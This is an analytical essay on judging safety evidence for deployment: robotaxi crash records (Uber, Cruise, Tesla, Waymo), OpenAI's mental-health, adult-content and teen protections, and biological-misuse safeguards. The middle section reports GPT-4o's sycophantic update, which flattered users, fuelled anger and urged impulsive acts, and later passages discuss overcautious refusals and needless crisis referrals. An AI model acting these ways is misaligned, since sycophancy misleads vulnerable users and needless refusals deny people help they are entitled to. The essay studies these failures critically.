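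Uber's crash record revealed little of the danger. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them. In two, the Uber car hit a bent post or a parked car, and in the other two, a passer-by vandalised it. The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although operators told investigators that they often met them. A review of those encounters might have exposed the problem.

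On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier path with each change. It identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about one second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

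The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, with no reprimands and a reward for good performance. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked her recordings. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards where she kept her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

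People who supervise a machine that rarely needs help tend to stop watching it, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A second operator might have noticed and said something. The NTSB found that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the first and made Uber's weak oversight worse, though it did not claim that a second operator would have prevented the death.

The evidence about Volvo's braking system is better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the real system might have done worse.

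Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and Volvo's braking switched on. Engineers had solved the radar conflict by changing the frequency of Uber's radars. The company also limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and monitored the operators' attention in real time.

### Cruise: approval and suspension within three months

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had already removed the safety drivers from many of its cars, so it was asking to expand an existing driverless service.

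Cruise had reported that in its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in similar conditions. Because no safety driver could intervene, these miles were useful evidence about ordinary collisions. But they were poor evidence about serious ones, since at Kalra and Paddock's average rate, human drivers would have caused fewer than one reported injury over that distance. The city's fire department also complained that driverless cars kept getting in the way of its crews, which a collision count does not measure. John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who voted for the expansion, acknowledged that the data did not yet allow a comparison with human drivers, but said he believed in the technology's potential.

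On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. A safety driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car. Such an unusual sequence is unlikely to appear in a million miles of driving, so testers would have had to think of it and simulate it.

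California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said that the company had not initially shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. The department reversed course quickly, in three weeks, but it depended on Cruise for much of its evidence.

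### Tesla's 380,000 miles

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. It began removing them on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. The record with monitors had not been especially good. By February, Tesla had reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles. NHTSA had also looked into videos of the cars driving on the wrong side of the road (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*).

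On a call with investors in July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". Any incidents Tesla had reported involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*.

Even if Tesla had had no crashes in 380,000 miles, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate would be 3/380,000, or one per 127,000 miles. According to Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, human drivers in the US have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. That record could therefore not rule out a crash rate about four times the human benchmark. To rule out anything worse than the benchmark, Tesla would have needed 1.5 million miles without a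 crash.

A fleet with the benchmark's crash rate would have about a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a crash, and a fleet with twice that rate would have about a 22% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.22/0.47, or a little under 0.5. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore put the odds of the higher rate at about 1 to 2 after 380,000 miles without a crash.

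But Elluswamy did not say that there had been no crashes, and it is unclear what he meant by "notable". If he meant crashes that injured someone, the record is even weaker evidence. Average human drivers would cause about 0.3 reported injuries in that distance, so they would cause none about three-quarters of the time. A count of zero is informative only if the company defines the event before it starts counting.

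His description of the incidents was also hard to reconcile with Tesla's own reports. Two days before the call, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described four new incidents. In two, another vehicle reversed into the Tesla. In the third, the Tesla drove into a metal chain across a car park entrance in Dallas at 5 mph. In the fourth, a remote operator drove a stuck car into a tree stump in Houston at 2 mph. Electrek does not say whether each car had a monitor on board. However, the chain and stump crashes both happened in May, a month in which Motorhead counts three driverless crashes, so they may well have happened during the 380,000 miles.

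An "unsupervised" Tesla still has a human safeguard, a remote operator in another building. By November 2026, Motorhead had found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, two of them from before Tesla began removing safety monitors. Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, so the crash rate without them remains unknown. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) notes that every takeover in the crash reports resulted in a collision. That would be true even if remote operators were excellent, because a takeover that goes well does not produce a crash report. Electrek makes a similar remark but adds that nobody can calculate a rate from the reports.

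The mileage was also less varied than Elluswamy's mention of six cities suggests. Tesla had launched unsupervised rides in three of them, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, only that month, according to EVwire's *Tesla Q2 2026 earnings results*. Houston had just three active cars and Dallas seven, according to a June count.

Newer data have superseded the claim. The newsletter Motorhead counts 24 crashes of driverless cars in NHTSA's reports from May to September 2026, over nearly 2 million miles, or about one per 83,000 miles (95% interval: one per 56,000 to one per 130,000). Three crashes happened each month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. Motorhead calls this a surge, but if its mileage figure and Tesla's are comparable, mileage grew even faster, so the crash rate per mile fell after July. The numbers are small enough that the fall could be chance.

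The driverless rate is also lower than the rate of one per 57,000 miles with monitors, but this comparison cannot show how removing the monitors affected safety. Tesla had changed the software and the service area in the meantime, and with so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance.

Tesla also has a new vehicle to evaluate, the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi. Loynds reports eight Cybercab crashes in NHTSA's data by November 2026, two months after public rides began. Four of the cars were driverless and four had a human supervisor. Without the miles each group drove, these counts do not show which was safer.

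### What counts as a crash

NHTSA's robotaxi reports include events that few human drivers would tell anyone about. One Tesla report concerns contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph, and another concerns a pothole. The usual human benchmark counts only police-recorded crashes, so comparing the two makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

Analysts try to correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported human crashes. Jacobs gives an adjusted rate of one crash per 200,000 miles, while Kalra and Paddock use figures equivalent to one per 262,000. Tesla's cars, with monitors on board, had nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one per 55,000. That is nine times the police-reported rate but less than four times Jacobs's adjusted rate. Even the adjusted rate may leave out minor contacts, such as a car touching a dumpster at walking pace.

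National statistics also count a collision between two cars as one crash, whereas a robotaxi company counts every crash that its own cars are in. If every crash involved two vehicles, a rate of one crash per 500,000 miles of driving would mean that each vehicle was in a crash once per 250,000 miles, which is the fairer benchmark for a robotaxi company. Against this benchmark, the bound from Tesla's 380,000 miles allows a crash rate twice the human one, rather than four times.

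Companies also like to exclude crashes that were not their fault, and Tesla has a reasonable case for doing so. For nearly a year, it was the only robotaxi company to redact the descriptions in all its crash reports. The full text became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that it revealed two crashes under remote control, but careless human drivers caused most of the others, according to Electrek. However, the benchmark for human drivers includes crashes that were not their fault, so an analyst who excludes such crashes for robotaxis has to exclude them from the benchmark too. A car that brakes abruptly for no reason may also cause people to run into it, even if the law blames them.

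Finally, the miles and crashes used to calculate a crash rate have to cover the same driving. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles by July 2026, including the 380,000 miles without a monitor in the car. The car that hit the chain in Dallas had no passenger. If Tesla's total leaves out miles driven empty between rides, but its crash reports include crashes on those miles, dividing crashes by miles overstates the crash rate.

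### Waymo's longer record

Waymo had driven 220 million miles without anyone at the wheel by March 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is nearly 600 times the distance Tesla cited. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, Waymo's mileage is enough to detect a 20% improvement over human drivers in injuries or crashes, but too little to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, even if its cars had never been in a fatal crash.

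A Waymo team published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). Relative to human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% interval, 39% to 99%). They had 96% fewer intersection crashes between vehicles that injured someone (87% to 99%). The first interval is wide because serious injuries are rare, but even its lower end is a large improvement.

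These outcomes are harder to dispute than minor scrapes, because people usually report a serious injury whoever was driving. The comparison still has weaknesses. Waymo's employees carried it out, and they had to estimate how often people would have crashed on the streets Waymo uses and how many injuries the police never hear about. The human drivers include people who were drunk or in old cars with poor brakes, so a sober professional in a new car would be a tougher comparison. The results also apply only to Waymo's cars in those cities, with Waymo's remote staff available to advise them, so they do not show that Tesla's cars are safe without a monitor.

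All the cars in a fleet run similar software, so a single flaw can affect every one of them. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software had caused crashes into chains, gates and other barriers. Shared flaws violate the assumption that each mile is an independent trial. If an update introduces a flaw, the millions of miles driven before it offer limited reassurance. But a developer that finds a flaw can correct it across the whole fleet at once.

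### What delay costs

Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can also fail to show that a car is safer than a human driver when it is, and that this "could delay the introduction of potentially beneficial technology". About 32,700 people died on US roads in 2013. If self-driving cars did all the driving and had a 20% lower death rate, they would save about 6,500 lives a year. Requiring 11 billion miles of test driving first, which would take a hundred cars roughly 500 years, would be a bad policy.

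Keeping a safety driver in a safe car can cause deaths indirectly, because it makes the service too expensive to grow and people go on driving themselves. The number of deaths depends on how quickly driverless cars would otherwise replace human driving, which nobody knows. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that imperfect cars might improve faster if companies deployed them sooner, and so save more lives overall.

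The loss ratio, L, gives some support to this argument. Suppose a company's cars are either twice as deadly as human drivers or half as deadly. Over 100 million miles, the dangerous version would cause about 1.1 extra deaths, and the safe version would prevent about 0.5. Counting only deaths, L is 2, so removing the drivers makes sense if the odds that the cars are the dangerous version are at most 1 to 2, a probability of one in three.

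There are good reasons to set the bar higher. The people a robotaxi might hit have not agreed to be part of a test. A bad crash can also set back the whole technology, as RAND warned seven years before the Cruise crash. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days of losing its California permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. If removing safety drivers too early delays safer cars by years, L should also include the lives lost to that delay, which could easily outnumber the deaths in the crashes themselves.

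The argument about delay is most convincing for small trials. Average human drivers would cause about 0.02 deaths in 2 million miles, so even a fleet five times as deadly would cause only about 0.1 on average, and the company would learn how often its cars crash without a driver. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies of this kind, with scheduled safety reviews and rules that regulators can change as the evidence comes in. The argument is weaker for putting thousands of driverless cars on the road at once, because the company would be exposing many more people to a risk it had not yet measured.

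## ChatGPT's mental-health and adult-content restrictions

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond carefully to people who seem suicidal, delusional or too attached to it, and to refuse requests for erotica. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and could relax its restrictions in most cases.

OpenAI rarely knows whether a conversation has hurt someone, because the harm happens later and somewhere else, whereas a robotaxi company usually knows when one of its cars has hit something. OpenAI therefore judges the risk mainly from ChatGPT's replies, using automated tests, user ratings and expert opinion. Six months before Altman's announcement, some experts' opinions of an update had conflicted with the user ratings, and OpenAI had followed the ratings.

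### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

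Before the launch, the model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the favorable test results and the testers' impressions. It launched the model, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

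None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, plus some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. Since people often like being agreed with, a sycophantic model may well score higher on these measures than a balanced one, and testing it on more users would not have fixed this. Suppose 80% of sycophantic updates would win such a test, and 60% of balanced ones. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so it slightly raises the odds that the update is sycophantic.

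OpenAI had also added a training reward for replies that users rated thumbs-up rather than thumbs-down. This and other changes had each looked beneficial, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In effect, OpenAI unintentionally relaxed a safeguard, then checked the result with the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem.

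OpenAI responded by committing to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it might release some updates to volunteers first.

These rules give expert testers more influence, but they don't specify how much unease is enough to stop a launch. Testers who dislike every change of tone would block many harmless updates. OpenAI could learn how far to trust the testers by recording their verdicts before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards. That would take a while, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

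### Tightening, then a promise to relax

Over the following months, reports of users in crisis accumulated. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published in September, announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Some users objected when the model changed in the middle of a chat. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" and explained that the switch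 was temporary and applied to one message at a time. On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress more reliably.

Altman made his announcement on X eleven days later. He said that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December, as it introduced better ways to tell adults from children. The company published its evidence on mental health on 27 October, almost two weeks after his announcement. It may have had the results earlier, but outsiders could not check them when he made the claim.

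### The evidence of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) draws on three kinds of evidence. OpenAI estimated from real use how often people showed signs of trouble and how often the model's replies fell short of the company's guidelines. It also ran more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each category and had an AI model grade the replies. Finally, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones.

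| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in replies that break the guidelines, in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Test replies that follow the guidelines, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| The same, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
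| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The 0.15% for suicide is the share of people whose conversations include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. All three shares are rough estimates. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them could greatly alter the results.

Part of the rise from 27% to 92% may come from how OpenAI chose the test cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so even an unchanged model would probably do better on a second attempt at cases chosen for its failures. This effect is unlikely to account for all of the 65-point gain, but it makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. Because the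 cases are unusually hard, the remaining 8% also overstates how often the model fails in ordinary use, as OpenAI points out.

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did, a 39% fall in undesirable replies. The two results do not contradict each other, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that the clinicians judged undesirable. The fall could be from 10% to about 6% or from 50% to about 30%, and these would justify very different decisions.

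The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The agreement expected by chance depends on how many replies they rated undesirable. If two clinicians each rated half the replies undesirable at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If each rated a fifth undesirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, so 71% would be barely better than chance. Averaging over hundreds of replies reduces the effect of these disagreements, provided the clinicians don't share a bias. OpenAI didn't report how often its automated grader agreed with the clinicians.

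The evidence suggests that the October model was better. According to a New York Times account on the MIT Media Lab's website, one of the lab's research groups also found a significant improvement in simulated mental-health crises. But the safeguard confounds all these results. OpenAI measured a cautious model and sent sensitive conversations to safer models, so the results cannot show how people would fare with a warmer, less restricted model. Altman could reasonably reply that the protections for people in crisis would stay. The decision would then depend on how many people in crisis the system fails to recognise, which OpenAI did not publish.

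OpenAI could measure the effect directly in a trial, by giving a random group of adults the relaxed version and comparing their conversations with those of a control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08% of users in a week, it would need about 1.2 million people in each group, even if it could detect the signs perfectly. If the rise were real, about 120 more people in the relaxed group would show such signs each week. That would be serious harm, but a rise of the same size across a billion users would affect 100,000 people a week.

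### Small rates and hidden groups

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to company figures in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a report by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. If OpenAI's percentages from 2025 still hold, about 700,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

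If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to 1% of those 1.5 million people, it would affect 15,000 people a week. At 0.01%, it would affect 150. A test of 1,000 conversations could rule out the higher rate, but it could not show that the true rate was as low as 0.01%. Even if the model passed all 1,000 and they were typical of real conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 4,500 people a week. The benefits also grow with the number of users. If good replies lead 1% of the same group to seek help, that is also 15,000 people, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide would forgo that benefit.

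Long conversations give the model more chances to fail. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, a conversation with ten replies has about a 1% chance of containing an unsafe one, and a conversation with 200 replies has about an 18% chance. This assumes the risk per reply stays constant, but OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations are particularly challenging for its models. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

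An average can also improve while the most vulnerable people become worse off. Suppose 1% of users are highly vulnerable and receive bad replies 10% of the time, while everyone else receives them 1% of the time. If an update raises the first rate to 12% and lowers the second to 0.25%, the overall rate falls from 1.09% to 0.37%, a reduction of about 66%. Nothing in OpenAI's evidence suggests that this happened, but a 65% fall in the average is compatible with it. OpenAI would need to report results separately for vulnerable people to rule it out.

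It isn't obvious which users are vulnerable. Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental-health professionals told the New York Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5–15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Most people in that group will never have a crisis, with or without a chatbot, so the figure is a better guide to how many people to monitor than to how many will be harmed.

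The MIT lab's earlier research with OpenAI, published in March 2025, had produced troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm. Even if their criticism was fair, a reminder to take a break takes little effort to add and is easy to remove, so weak evidence was enough to justify trying it.

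### Adult mode and its delays

Altman wanted to release "adult mode" in December 2025. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that Altman instead declared a "code red" that month and told teams to concentrate on the main product. The new target was the first quarter of 2026.

Some of the strongest opposition came from experts OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published within hours of Altman's post, introduced them. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Its members argued that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access it. One warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The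 company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Employees had separately warned about compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content.

Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, also objected to the plan and later lost her job. OpenAI says this was because of a sex discrimination complaint against her, which she denies, and was unrelated to her objections.

The council's warning about dependence was an untested prediction. OpenAI's October results didn't contradict it, because the company had measured emotional reliance on a chatbot that refused to write erotica. With GPT-4o, OpenAI could at least weigh the experts' doubts against data from the product it was about to release, but for adult mode there was no comparable public data on either side.

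In March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*). The Decoder adds that internal concerns and technical problems contributed. Later that month OpenAI put the feature on indefinite hold, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, which also mentions investors' worries. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotica (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). OpenAI never published a readiness criterion for adult mode, so outsiders cannot tell from the delay whether the feature failed a safety test or was just given lower priority than other projects.

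### What the 12% error means

Adult mode depends on telling adults from minors. Teenagers who give their real age when they sign up receive extra protections automatically. OpenAI began using age prediction in January 2026 to identify those who don't, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026). The system uses information such as the topics a person discusses and the times of day they are active to estimate whether they are under 18.

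The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder's summary is not entirely clear about what this is a percentage of. It most naturally means that the system missed 12% of minors, or 120,000 in every million. It could also mean that 12% of the accounts classified as adult belonged to minors. That is implausible, because the same report puts under-18 users at about 100 million a week, roughly a tenth of the total, so the system would be doing no better than chance.

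With 100 million minors, a 12% error rate would let 12 million through. The number who could reach erotica might be much smaller, because the system does not need to predict the age of teenagers who state it truthfully. Altman had also promised erotica only to verified adults. If everyone had to prove their age with an identity document, a wrong prediction alone would not give a minor access. OpenAI also said it would use the under-18 version whenever it could not confidently confirm someone's age, according to Fortune (2025). In response to the 12% figure, it said its system performed to industry standards (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*), which does not establish whether those standards are good enough for this purpose.

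The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version and worried that proving their age would put their privacy at risk. They can prove it through Persona, an outside company that checks identities.

OpenAI can miss fewer minors by misclassifying more adults. Suppose a stricter setting cut the share of minors it missed from 12% to 6% but raised the share of adults it misclassified from 2% to 5%. With 100 million minors and 900 million adults, 6 million more minors would receive protection, and 27 million more adults would have to verify their age or accept the teenage rules. The stricter setting is worthwhile if missing a minor is more than 4.5 times as bad as inconveniencing an adult. The adult error rates are invented, and outsiders cannot judge OpenAI's choice unless it publishes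 the real ones.

### Tests of ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI has since worked on risks that become clear only over many messages. In a 2026 update, it described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise such risks, so far only for self-harm and harm to others. Its internal tests found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday replies with and without the summaries. User preferences are poor evidence of safety, as the GPT-4o update showed, but they are better evidence of how much a safeguard inconveniences users. Here they suggest that the summaries inconvenience most people very little.

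Independent tests have been less favourable. In November 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but still failed to recognise other conditions common among young people. OpenAI's tests that autumn had concentrated on psychosis, mania, suicide and emotional reliance, so good results on them were only weak evidence of how ChatGPT would handle other conditions, such as eating disorders.

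On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Its rules for them forbid romantic language, suggestions that the chatbot has feelings, and first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is not graphic. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September, eating disorders. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

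Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a referral to a hotline, a professional or a medical service. ChatGPT made such a referral in 77% of cases before the launch and 74% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance with 201 prompts. The share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, which is harder to attribute to chance. For depression it fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also suggested telling a trusted adult more often, in 94% of cases, up from 87%.

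Common Sense Media acknowledges that the comparison can't show that the new protections caused any of this, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. The organisation also did not measure how often its reviewers agreed. The reviewers judged much of what ChatGPT told teenagers in crisis to be clinically sound. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not provide methods of self-harm. Its rating rests largely on omitted referrals, since Common Sense Media required a referral in at least 95% of the cases that called for one.

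The parental alerts did worse. Testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but received no parental alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. That may explain some of the failures, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. On accounts with weeks of disturbing conversations, testers received four alerts in total. The two before the launch took three hours and three days to arrive, and the two after it arrived within an hour.

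Testers also used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to discuss school, puberty and lifts from their parents. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to its teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this. If the system missed only 12% of minors and each account were an independent trial, even three misses in a row would happen less than 0.2% of the time. But the accounts were new and run by adults, so the result is stronger evidence that age prediction is slow than that it misses most real teenagers.

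Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version does not behave very differently from the old one, and that parents would have no way of noticing. The organisation wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. Doing so would take away the clinically sound answers that the organisation's own reviewers found, and many teenagers would probably turn to other chatbots, several of which did badly in its 2025 test. Fixing the alerts and adding hotline numbers would have much smaller drawbacks.

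### Adults' freedom and unproven harms

Altman's case for relaxing the restrictions rests on autonomy. He wrote that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to age limits for films, according to Fortune (2025). Adults can legally read and write erotica, and developers need a better reason than their own discomfort to make a chatbot refuse to help. Overcautious filters can also block frank conversations about sexual health or relationships, which some people find hard to have with anyone else.

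Mental-health safeguards also burden people who don't need them. In a million users, about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. That error rate is probably acceptable if a flag leads only to a more careful reply, but it could easily be unacceptable if a flag ends the conversation or alerts someone else. Crisis referrals can also lose their effect if ChatGPT gives them too often. Common Sense Media's experts judged that none of its 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis referral, but ChatGPT gave referrals in response to 27 of them.

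Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's suicide, but those causal claims are unproven. Among a billion users, many will have a crisis in any given year whether or not they talk to a chatbot, and distress may lead people to use it more. The New York Times cases have the same limitation, since journalists went looking for them and had no comparison group. Even when a chat log shows that a model encouraged a delusion, we can't tell from it what would have happened without the model. The lack of proof isn't evidence of safety either, because OpenAI sees the conversations but seldom learns what happened to the people.

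Altman's announcement combined two decisions that need different evidence. Relaxing how ChatGPT responds to possible delusions or suicidal thoughts could lead to deaths, and the October 2025 results do not show that it would be safe. Erotica for age-verified adults is easier to justify because they would be choosing it for themselves and identity checks would keep out most minors, though some would borrow an adult's account. The council's concern about dependence would remain. OpenAI could test it with a trial that offers the feature to a limited number of verified adults and follows the heaviest users for several months. Before starting, it would decide how much compulsive use or withdrawal from other people would make it end the trial.

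## Biological-misuse safeguards when tests cannot rule out danger

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. They also run classifiers, separate programs that read conversations and block dangerous answers. To decide whether a model needs these safeguards, a company has to estimate the model's uplift, which is how much using it increases a person's ability to do a task. The company cannot wait and count cases of misuse, because a single case could kill thousands of people.

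In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards, although neither could tell whether the uplift from its newest model had reached a dangerous level.

### Protection without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. The company's policy required this standard for any model that had reached a danger threshold or that the company had not yet found to be far enough below it. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. These included real-time classifiers, rewards for people who found ways around them, and security controls to keep anyone from stealing the model and running it without the classifiers.

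In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as the ability to give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. But its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented this caution as an example for other developers.

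OpenAI's test results were mixed. The agent beat the average human score on questions about failed virology experiments, but scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still lack practical skills and judgement.

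Some of the tests were very small. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten hard questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent were no better than o3 and the questions were equally hard, it would get at least four right about 5% of the time. The agent did worse than o3 in two other SecureBio tests. But the product had apparently changed during testing and started answering after a few seconds of reasoning instead of a long search, so taking those low scores at face value would have been falsely reassuring.

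Both companies made protections easier to add than to remove. Both added protections while in doubt, but Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. OpenAI tied its safeguards to the High classification, which implies it could drop them from a model it judged to be below High. This asymmetry is sensible when the loss ratio is high.

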